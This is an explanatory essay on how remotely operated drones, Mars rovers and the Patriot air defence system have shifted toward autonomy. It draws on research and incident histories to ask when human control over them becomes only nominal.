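# How remotely controlled systems become autonomous, and how to tell when human control is only nominal

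## Remote control, supervision, autonomy and nominal control

A person steers a remotely controlled machine from a distance through a communications link. Aircraft, mining trucks, planetary rovers, road vehicles and weapons have all been operated this way, and in each field engineers have since moved some of the steering and decision-making into software. A person usually still monitors the machine or approves its proposed actions. How much that person can change varies widely, and job titles and written procedures do not reliably show it.

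The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a scenario with a soldier and an armed drone. An imagined variation on it covers the whole range of control in a few minutes of flight. The operator launches the drone behind her own lines and steers it by hand, watching through its nose camera. Beyond the last friendly position she switches on a cruise mode, and the drone holds its height and follows a road by itself while she watches the video, ready to take back control. Three armoured vehicles come into view and the software draws a box around each. She confirms the leading one as the target. Four hundred metres short of it, jamming cuts the link and her screen goes dark, but the drone flies on. Dust briefly hides the leading vehicle and the tracking software loses it. When the dust thins, the software locks on to the vehicle behind and steers the drone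 into that one.

While she steered by hand, the drone was under remote control, which engineers also call teleoperation, in which a person at a distance steers the machine continuously through the link. During the cruise along the road, it was under supervised autonomy, in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. After the jamming, it was under full autonomy, in which the machine completes the task, including its key decisions, with no person able or expected to intervene. The jamming triggered full autonomy without anyone choosing it at that moment, because someone had earlier accepted a setting that allowed it.

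Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, makes much the same distinctions, and adds that supervision ranges from watching the machine continuously to being consulted only when it needs help. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated ground robots, describe a continuum from three kinds of teleoperation to supervised autonomy. They note that real systems blend these modes as the terrain or the operator's workload changes. Military writers more often describe a person as "in", "on" or "off" the loop, meaning directly involved, overseeing, or absent. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects that the image of a loop suits simple, linear systems, and that finding a human somewhere in or on the loop gives reassurance that may be unwarranted.

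### One machine, several functions

Autonomy belongs to a machine's individual functions, and part of the trouble is that people apply these words to whole machines. The drone has at least three functions that matter here: navigation, target selection (the choice of which particular object or person to attack) and stopping. During the cruise the software navigated, but the operator still chose the target and could call off the attack. Once the link dropped, the software took over terminal guidance, the automatic steering of a weapon over the last part of its flight, and nobody could stop the attack. The European Defence Agency's working group lists as one drawback of such drones that an attack can't be aborted when no human controls the final approach.

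Until the dust cloud, the target was still the one the operator had chosen, even though she could no longer see it. If the air had stayed clear, the drone would have hit that vehicle. The attack would have been autonomous in that the drone steered itself and she could not stop it, but she would have chosen the target. Designers decide whether a drone that loses its target looks for the same one again or finds another, and the working group says operators need to learn in training which it will do.

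Other systems divide control between people and machines differently. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, is highly automated but, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, uses a low level of autonomy only when it loses the link to its remote operators. It then lands itself at an emergency airfield. This is its lost-link behaviour, which is what a machine is set to do when communications fail. A chemical plant may run and shut down automatically while people still start it up by hand. Anyone who says "a human is in control" therefore needs to specify which function the human controls and when. For example, an army can truthfully say that a soldier selects every target even if no soldier can recall the weapon.

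### Meaningful and nominal control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 popularised it. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, traces the phrase to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise matters more, because it rules out many arrangements that include a person.

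Meaningful human control requires that a person can make informed, timely choices that affect what the system does. This standard remains contested, and states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not agreed on a definition. The opposite is nominal human control, in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or means to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe the result as an illusion of control. They mention that an organisation might keep such a person anyway to satisfy a policy, or to serve as a "moral crumple zone" by absorbing the blame when something goes wrong.

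Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, also report six dimensions of human control that a NATO exploratory team developed. The failures listed beside them are invented examples.

| Dimension | What its failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice among the possible actions | The screen offers "strike now" and "strike in five minutes", and no way to refuse |
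| Ability to affect what the system does | The operator presses stop, and the machine is out of radio range |
| Time to decide and act | A warning leaves two seconds for a judgement that takes ten |
| Understanding of the situation | The camera shows a lorry but not the people sheltering behind it |
| Understanding of the system | The map shows a vehicle's position, and the operator does not know that the position is four minutes old |
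| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | The operator knows that the drone follows vehicles, but not what it does when it loses one |

The NATO team treated all six as matters of degree that shift during a mission. This is realistic, but the list reflects specialists' judgment and sets no thresholds for how little of each is too little. Intervention rates, which measure how often people correct a machine, and approval rates, which measure how often they accept its proposals, are attempts to supply some numbers. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which drew on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists, is more precise. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can influence its use. All three are required, so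 control is nominal if any one is missing, as when an operator has perfect information but no working radio link.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) sets similar conditions: the human operator must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation, be able to scrutinise the machine's choices instead of over-trusting them, and be able to abort. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence for these conditions because Bode also led the AutoPractices project.

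Researchers disagree about when a person has to exercise control. Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible and that control in advance may then be the only kind available. A commander can limit where a weapon operates, for how long and what it may do, and set the conditions under which it must abort. The European Defence Agency's working group calls this a "human-before-the-loop" approach. Bode and Watts, by contrast, regard the interaction between person and machine at the point of use as decisive. In the drone example, if the commander had established that only enemy vehicles were using that road, the strike could count as controlled on the advance-control view. It would still fail Bode and Watts's conditions, because nobody could examine or stop the switch to another vehicle. Advance control seems defensible to the extent that the commander could predict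 what the machine would do, so the case for it is weaker if the commander did not know that the drone might pick a new target.

Another complaint is about people who have the means to intervene but may never use them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a user can have all the infrastructure of meaningful control without being obliged to activate it, and that control cannot consist in "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". Strictly, such a user is not yet a nominal controller, because she could still change the outcome. Whether she could still do so after months of never intervening is a separate question, to which the older research on automation is directly relevant.

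### What pushes machines towards autonomy

Boardman and McNeish list several conditions that make live supervision unworkable. An adversary or the environment may block communications. Events may move faster than a person can respond. One person may have too many machines to supervise or too much information to digest.

Losing the link matters most when the machine has no safe state, meaning a condition it can enter without causing harm. A lorry that loses contact can usually brake and stand still. An aircraft cannot, so its designers have to give it some ability to act without the operator, which is a degree of autonomy. If latency, the delay between an event at the machine and the arrival of the operator's response, is too long, the response arrives after the situation has changed. This can also happen over a perfect connection when the operator has little time to decide. Workload has a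 more gradual effect, as each additional machine leaves the operator a little less attention for the others.

These engineering reasons can be good ones, but organisations may also adopt autonomy simply because it is convenient. Several systems, including the Patriot missile battery, have an automatic mode, and operators may leave it on because that is easier. Private cars are a milder example. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites research suggesting that drivers often get driver-assistance features because they come with a newer car, and learn what the features do while using them. Sometimes the features arrive overnight in a software update with a page of notes. In practice the reasons mix, and an organisation that adopted autonomy for convenience can often point to a poor communications link as well.

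### Why nobody notices

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) gave a general account of how an organisation can change a great deal without deciding to. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers press for efficiency, which moves people away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways of doing things, which moves them away from overwork. Both pressures move people towards the safety boundary through constant small adjustments to local conditions, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of molecules in a gas.

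People working in hazardous systems get little warning that they are approaching an accident, because these systems have several layers of defence. When someone breaches one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. A human supervisor is one such defence. If she stops checking the machine's proposals and the machine happens to be right, the day's results look the same as if she had checked every one. Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. For human control, that would mean finding a way to detect its loss before an accident reveals it.

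His evidence came from field studies and from the records of disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrügge, where people in separate departments had each been saving money in ways that made sense locally. Disaster records leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how common it is.

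Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, found something similar in a friendly-fire accident. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS, an airborne radar and command aircraft, was controlling both flights, as Leveson, Allen and Storey recount in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*. Almost two years of investigation turned up no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributed the shootdown partly to "practical drift", the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure. *Practical drift and logistics policy* (Paparone and Topic, 2015) summarises the process. Units rotated in and out, and each made sensible local adjustments. After dozens of these, the original order for coordinating flights was still in force but had lost much of its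 relevance.

Snook built his explanation from the details of one accident, so it is a well-documented possibility but provides no evidence of how often such accidents happen. The case is useful here because no autonomous machine was involved. The controllers had a radar, radios and formal authority over both flights, yet the helicopters were still shot down. An investigator who had read only the written orders the day before would have concluded that the controllers had effective control.

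Bode and Watts describe the equivalent process with machines. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four of them. As militaries delegated one task after another, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them, and this smaller role came to seem normal though no government had announced it as policy. The four detailed cases are again failures, and Bode and Watts openly argue for a treaty, but their catalogue covers far more systems than those four.

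In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that even a supervisor who sits at her screen exactly as the rules require may be unable to do the job. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. It also requires knowledge of the process, which people acquire by controlling it and retrieve easily only if they use it often. Finally, the supervisor needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manually run plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out, whereas a supervisor who has to take over suddenly acts on minimal information. Because she takes over when something has already gone wrong, she needs more than ordinary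 skill at a time when lack of practice has reduced hers.

A person supervising a computer cannot check its decisions in real time, because the designers installed it to decide faster or better than a person. She can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is hard to see what she would judge them by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The problem gets worse when the system rarely fails, because its operators then get almost no practice. The user with the untouched kill-switch eventually loses the ability to use it for the same reason.

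Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and aircraft cockpits, and from cases she knew, rather than from an experiment of her own. She remarked that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. If that holds generally, a trial in which experienced drivers or pilots supervise a new machine will overstate how much control their replacements will have ten years later.

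She drew on the vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. The finding concerns screens where little happens, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an operator who faces a stream of proposals all day, since that operator may be fully attentive but focused on the wrong thing.

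Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a machine's incorrect direction. They trace the bias to the user's experience and confidence, the design of the interface, and the organisation's training and rules, with case studies for each. The bias is hard to detect from outside because a supervisor who agrees with a correct machine out of habit behaves just like one who agrees after thinking. Their behaviour differs only when the machine is wrong and evidence of the error is within reach. The British Post Office had plenty of evidence that its accounting system was faulty, but people there found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that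 the software was wrong, which led to 736 wrongful prosecutions.

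## Signal delay and lost links: Mars rovers and Reaper drones

Signal delay is easier to study than the other pressures towards autonomy, because an experimenter can add it to a task and remove it. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, mechanical engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this in the early 1960s with a remote manipulator, a mechanical hand that copies the movements of a distant operator's hand. They had space exploration in mind. An operator on Earth who sends a command to the Moon through a relay satellite waits five or six seconds to see its effect.

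### Move and wait

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block using a simple remote-controlled device that slid in two directions and opened and closed its jaws. They worked with either no delay or a delay of 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports further experiments in which most operators adopted the same method without instruction. They made a movement without seeing its result, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next one. An operator who keeps moving while watching a delayed picture tends to correct the same error twice.

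Operators did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take under delay from trials without any. In simplified form the rule is

T = t₀ + N × (d + r)

where T is the time with delay, t₀ the time without it, N the number of waits, d the delay and r a short reaction time. N rises with the difficulty of the task, which Ferrell measured by the logarithm of the distance to cover divided by the margin for error at the end. A longer reach or a tighter hole therefore means more waits.

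Suppose an operator with a live picture can put a peg in a hole in five seconds. With a delayed picture, the operator must also stop and wait twelve times, and each wait lasts for the delay plus a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, the job takes 5 + 12 × 3.7, or about 49 seconds. With the six-second lunar delay, it takes about 79 seconds. With a delay of forty minutes, roughly a signal's round trip to Mars when the planet is far from Earth, it takes eight hours.

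Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether the rule held for a more capable arm that could move and turn in every direction. He delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video recorder and playing the same tape back on a second. Three students who had never used a manipulator practised for four and a half hours each, then stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, for 360 trials in all.

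All the students moved and waited, though nobody had suggested it. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long, and Black attributed this ratio to the particular delay he had chosen. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, and average time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. The delay slowed precise work the most. Lining up an object at the end took a larger share of the total time than without the delay, while carrying it across the table took a smaller share. Waiting was hard too, because the students could not hold the control still for 3.5 seconds and their breathing alone shifted it.

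The experiment used only three students and some wooden blocks, but its result agrees with Ferrell's on a different machine. A bigger limitation is that wooden blocks stay where they are while the operator waits. Move-and-wait only works if the machine can wait safely and its surroundings don't change much in the meantime. That is usually true of a rover on Mars but never of an aircraft in flight.

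### Supervisory control

Radio signals can't travel faster than light, which limits how much the delay in Ferrell's rule can be shortened, but the number of waits can still be reduced. In IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer that could make limited decisions at the remote end, with a person supervising from home, an arrangement they called supervisory control. In a fast local loop, the computer moves the hand, reads its sensors and corrects the movement at once. In a slower outer loop, the operator sets a goal, waits, and looks at the result. If that reduces the twelve waits of the peg task to two, the lunar version takes about 17 seconds instead of 79, assuming the computer works as fast as a person would.

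Over short distances, they still thought it best to link the remote hand as tightly as possible to the operator's own. A computer became useful when the operator had other tasks to attend to, when noise or limited power degraded the signal, or when distance delayed it. These are still most of the reasons engineers give for autonomy.

Supervisory control can help even without a signal delay. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a manipulator with three increasingly automatic levels of supervisory control and found an advantage both with a three-second delay and with none. A machine's communications may therefore not fully explain why it became autonomous. An organisation may adopt automation to cope with a slow link and have good reasons to keep it after the link improves.

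### From waypoints to onboard navigation

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel one way. In December 2025 Mars was further away, and a signal took about twenty minutes. Rover teams face a much longer delay because they typically exchange instructions and results with a rover only about once a day. In Ferrell's terms, a drive is one move, and the wait lasts until the next planning session.

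For 28 years, human "drivers" at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers, have therefore studied images of the terrain and sketched a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover receives the whole plan and carries it out. The share of the driving between waypoints that the software handles has changed. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance that the newest rover, Perseverance, had covered in each driving mode by 11 December 2025.

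| Mode | What the software does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores any onboard analysis of the terrain | 23.42% |
| Guarded | Checks the terrain and stops if there is an obstacle | 0.61% |
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and keeps out of zones that people have marked as forbidden | 75.28% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the one usually given in public. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) puts the autonomous share of the journey at more than 90%, and Maimone and colleagues repeat that number on the page before their breakdown without explaining the difference. Presumably the higher figure uses a broader definition of autonomous driving or leaves out some drives. Three-quarters is the safer number because it refers to a defined driving mode.

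On either count, Perseverance's figure is far higher than that of the previous rover, Curiosity, which landed in 2012. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives about 6.2% for Curiosity. Both rovers face the same signal delay, so the delay cannot explain the difference. Maimone and colleagues credit a second computer with a co-processor that speeds up image analysis, and a mission plan that calls for long drives between sampling sites. Delay had made onboard navigation desirable for decades, but it became routine only when the hardware was fast enough and the mission called for long drives. On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for one Martian day, with 98% of that distance in the full avoidance mode.

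The software looks up to 15 metres ahead, compares possible paths wheel by wheel against the height of the ground, and picks one. Engineers have also widened the conditions in which it may do so. After landing, the software could not take Perseverance up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit that came from tests of a Curiosity test rover in sand. For two months in 2024, steep ground and dense rocks ruled out autonomous driving. After checking the effect in simulations, engineers raised limits and rewrote parts of the software. Perseverance later became the first rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees under autonomous navigation.

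The rover's autonomy grew gradually, but the process looks quite unlike the drift that Snook described. The engineers filed formal change requests, and reviewers had to accept the new software before anyone sent it to Mars. When the full-size test rover on Earth lacked some of its wheel motors and couldn't complete the trials, managers installed the update with the untested driving features switched off. Someone could probably find out when the rover gained a particular freedom and who agreed to it.

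A further change in February 2026 removed a step that had required people. Perseverance estimates its position by tracking features in its camera images, and the errors add up over a long drive and may reach 35 metres. An error that large could take the rover into known hazards, so it would stop early and wait for specialists on Earth to match its panorama to orbital images and send back a position, which could take a day or more. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes software that makes the same match on board in about two minutes, to within 25 centimetres. When the team tested it on 264 earlier stops, it found the right location every time. JPL's engineers can now command drives of potentially unlimited length.

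The old stops were a nuisance, but they made a person check where the rover was before it went on, even though nobody had designed them as oversight. Removing a technical limit can also remove an accidental checkpoint, and a regulator who read the announcement of a better positioning system would have little reason to ask whether one had been lost.

### What people on Earth still decide

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, an AI model. According to NASA, the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

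According to NASA's announcement, the model created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* differs slightly, reporting that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs that the model did not have showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the demonstration looking good, but this detail is useful because it shows that the reviewers had information the model lacked and used it to change the plan.

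The model saves labour. It did its planning on Earth, where the human planners also work, so signal delay did not drive this step. The engineers estimate that it will halve the time spent on route planning. The team that operates the rover's driving, arm and sampling systems is short-staffed. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left it during the roughly fifteen months their paper covers, and that budget cuts allowed it to replace only 40% of the staff it lost. None of these sources presents the AI planner as a response to the departures. But a short-staffed team with a tool expected to halve its route-planning time is under the kind of pressure that Rasmussen wrote about, and it could easily save more time by checking less.

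For now, people choose where the rover goes and which rocks it drills. They mark forbidden zones, set limits on tilt and wheel slip, and also override the software's safety checks. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that its position tracking kept failing, which halted two drives. For the next drive, the planners disabled the usual protection and required the tracking to succeed only once every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew from the design specifications that the rover could still free itself if its wheels turned through that distance without moving it forward. The tracking failed for the first 26 metres and then recovered.

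Before a drive, the planners do well by the usual conditions for meaningful control. They have hours to decide, good images, a simulator, and the power to change or cancel the plan. During the drive they have no control, and the rover avoids obstacles autonomously, though humans have chosen its destination and boundaries. Boardman and McNeish allow for this kind of advance control, and it seems real here because the planners can predict fairly well what the rover will do and because the rover can stop when conditions are uncertain. The planners can still get it wrong, as in 2009, when the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

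Two drives are too few to show whether the review of AI-made routes will stay this careful.

### Landing an aircraft over a satellite link

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are American military drones that crews fly from the ground, often from another continent. When the drone is beyond direct radio range, the link runs through a satellite. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a command takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the drone, and the video showing its effect takes just as long to return. Encryption, compression and relays add more delay, and crews commonly work with a total delay of a second or two.

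The delay hardly matters while an aircraft cruises on autopilot, but it does during landing. In one later manipulator simulation, people switched from continuous control to moving and then waiting at delays of a quarter of a second. A pilot a few metres above a runway cannot wait. If she corrects for a gust she sees a second late, the correction arrives after the aircraft has moved on, and her next one may make matters worse. As with Black's pegs, the delay causes the most trouble in the final, most precise part of the task.

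The Air Force first dealt with signal delay by putting a launch and recovery crew near the runway. That crew flew the take-off over a direct radio link with very little delay, passed control to a distant crew for the mission, and took it back for the landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a September 2023 flight in which a crew in Africa launched a Reaper and a National Guard crew in Ohio flew its mission.

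The division requires more people and equipment and adds a handover. In November 2015 a Reaper's starter-generator failed about 80 minutes into a flight, and its crew asked a nearby launch and recovery crew to take over. Aerotech News reports that a ground control station error followed and led to the intentional crash of the aircraft.

Automatic take-off and landing addresses the same problem by running the fast control loop on board, as Ferrell and Sheridan had suggested. Software holds the aircraft on its approach and corrects for gusts, so a crew on another continent can order a landing without steering it. In principle, this leaves the local crew with no flying to do, but local crews did not disappear at once. A deployed launch and recovery crew was operating a Reaper when it crashed in the US Africa Command area in November 2023, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated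 Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025).

Pilots had more control over the landing itself when they flew the drone down by hand than they do now that software lands it. But a pilot who sees a delayed picture can't control the result well, so her control is close to nominal. She may affect the outcome more by choosing when and where the software lands.

### When the link fails

A Reaper in flight has no safe state, so it needs a lost-link routine. The details vary by aircraft and software version, but the steps are generally these:

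1. The crew loads an emergency route with waypoints and altitudes, and updates it during the flight. A straight line home that was safe an hour ago may now cross a mountain or a border.
2. The aircraft's computer registers that no valid commands have arrived for a set time and starts the routine. If that time is very short, every brief interruption sets it off. If it is long, the aircraft carries on with its last instructions for longer.
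3. The aircraft goes to the planned altitude and follows the route, while air traffic controllers keep other traffic away from it.
4. The crew tries to restore the link, for instance by changing equipment or asking another ground station for help.
5. At the end of the route the aircraft circles. If a crew regains contact, it resumes control and brings the aircraft in. If nobody does, an aircraft with no means of landing itself eventually runs out of fuel.

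These steps require little judgement from the machine because people made the main decisions when they planned the route. The result can be no better than the last version of the route that the crew loaded.

The lost-link routine can also fail. On 20 April 2009 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact with its ground station, failed to return to its base and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Three weeks later another Predator lost its return link, the channel that carries data from the aircraft to the crew. It did not come back either, and searchers never found a crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). The second case suggests that the term "lost link" is too simple, because a link can fail in only one direction. A crew can stop receiving data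 while the aircraft still receives commands, and an onboard timer that checks only for commands will not detect the failure. These two losses don't show how often the routine fails.

### The Reaper of 13 September 2009

Early on 13 September 2009, the crew of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan lost "positive control" of the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains positive control as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it instructions. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed Air Force aircraft then brought it down in a remote northern area, where it hit a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of injuries or damage on the ground.

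Its short statement did not mention that the Reaper was armed and heading for the border with Tajikistan, or that controllers in the United States had repeatedly tried to regain control. It also omitted that commanders, as a last resort, sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, which fired a missile at the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* gave these details almost a year after the event, taking several of them from a New York Times report on military documents that WikiLeaks had disclosed.

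A working lost-link routine with a sensible route should have turned the aircraft towards home. Perhaps the routine never started, the stored route was wrong, or a fault kept the Reaper from steering, but the early accounts don't show which. An Air Force spokesman told Harwood that the service did not speculate on the causes of accidents, and the statement said there would be an investigation.

The Reaper's flight had become fully autonomous, though it involved nothing anyone would call intelligence. The crew in the United States formally remained its operators, but their control had suddenly become nominal. Only the people in the fighter could still affect the outcome. Air forces cannot count on this remedy, because it requires a suitable aircraft close enough to catch the drone before it leaves friendly airspace.

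### Automated flight and weapon release

The Reaper over Afghanistan was armed and out of control, but it was not choosing targets. Its lost-link routine dealt with flying. Software had taken over the cruise, the return home and eventually the landing, but the crew still released the weapons by command through the link.

The crew's control over release also fails in a comparatively safe direction: if the link drops before anyone has fired, nothing gets fired.

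In the newest uncrewed combat aircraft, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, software does the flying from the start. These jets will accompany crewed fighters. A person assigns a task, such as holding a position or searching an area, but does not steer, so losing the link need not interrupt the flight. The Air Force says people will still decide on the use of weapons. The Reaper's technical limits reinforced that rule, because it could not select a target without its crew. An aircraft whose software can find and track targets for its human partners already has most of what it needs to attack without them, and the remaining barrier is a permission that somebody can change.

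### What the machine may do when nobody can reach it

To find out how much a person really controls, an investigator can check what the machine is allowed to do, function by function, when it loses contact. Perseverance may drive within marked boundaries and below a set tilt. Since February 2026 it may also work out its position and continue where it once had to stop. A Reaper may fly a stored route and circle, while some of the strike drones in Ukraine may carry on and attack. US policy has a clause on what certain weapons may do after losing communications.

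Before the machine leaves, someone has to decide what it may do by itself. That decision doesn't depend on an operator's account of her own attentiveness. It is usually recorded as a setting, a stored route or a line in a specification, which an operator can read and a regulator can demand to see. Checking the record also reveals changes that a headline figure misses. The February update changed what Perseverance may do by itself, and would have done so even if the autonomous share of its driving had stayed the same.

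However, a machine may not do what its settings specify, and in 2009 three American drones lost contact and did not return. Regulators should therefore ask for the configuration file and for tests in which engineers deliberately cut the link, including in one direction at a time. The file should be dated, because crews rewrite emergency routes in flight and engineers change limits through software updates. Outsiders seldom get the settings of a military aircraft and may have to infer them from a single incident, in which a malfunction can look the same as behavior the settings allow. Even a machine with very strict lost-link rules may be under only nominal human control while the link is up, if its controller has stopped examining the actions it proposes.

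## The Patriot missile battery's automatic mode

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army first fielded in January 1984. The Army let it fire by itself because an incoming missile leaves so little time for a decision. Broken links and long signal delays don't explain the choice, since the crew works near the radar and launchers. The radar tracks objects in the air, and software classifies each track as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. Two operators in a control station see the results as symbols on a screen.

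### Consent and veto

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the fullest first-hand account, written by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. It describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if the operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

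The two modes may look much alike to an observer, because in both a person watches a screen and has the authority to prevent an attack. They differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether because she is distracted, confused, out of touch with headquarters or still working out what she is looking at. The battery holds its fire if it needs her consent, but fires if she has only a veto.

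*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, on which consent and veto are adjacent steps. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it gives her a limited time to object before it acts. If she does nothing, the computer therefore carries out its suggestion at step six but not at step five.

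Automatic mode is nominally supervised autonomy, but Hawley criticizes it for being mostly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which an operator could influence how the system chose and engaged its targets.

### A mode borrowed from another weapon

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's crew gave approval, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and confusing radar returns, where mistaken identity is far more likely.

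Some people in the Army wanted to make automatic mode the normal way of operating. Hawley took part in development studies that suggested this was a bad idea because the software was "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because the logic already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

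Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriots shot none down. He writes that the Army came home "very full of itself".

The 1991 Gulf War gave less reason for confidence in the Patriot's automatic mode than was supposed. According to official figures cited by Bode and Watts, Patriots destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A later congressional report put the overall figure below 9%. The war was therefore poor evidence of whether the automatic mode hit missiles, and of whether it would spare friendly aircraft in a more crowded sky.

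In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation and wrote a paper concluding that the Army was heading for trouble. He did not persuade the people developing the system and its training. Over the following years the Army made automatic mode its normal practice against missiles. It also assigned less experienced crews and trained them less, apparently believing that a more automated system needed less skill. These changes in the crews weakened human control without requiring any change to the software.

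### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They queried the track through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

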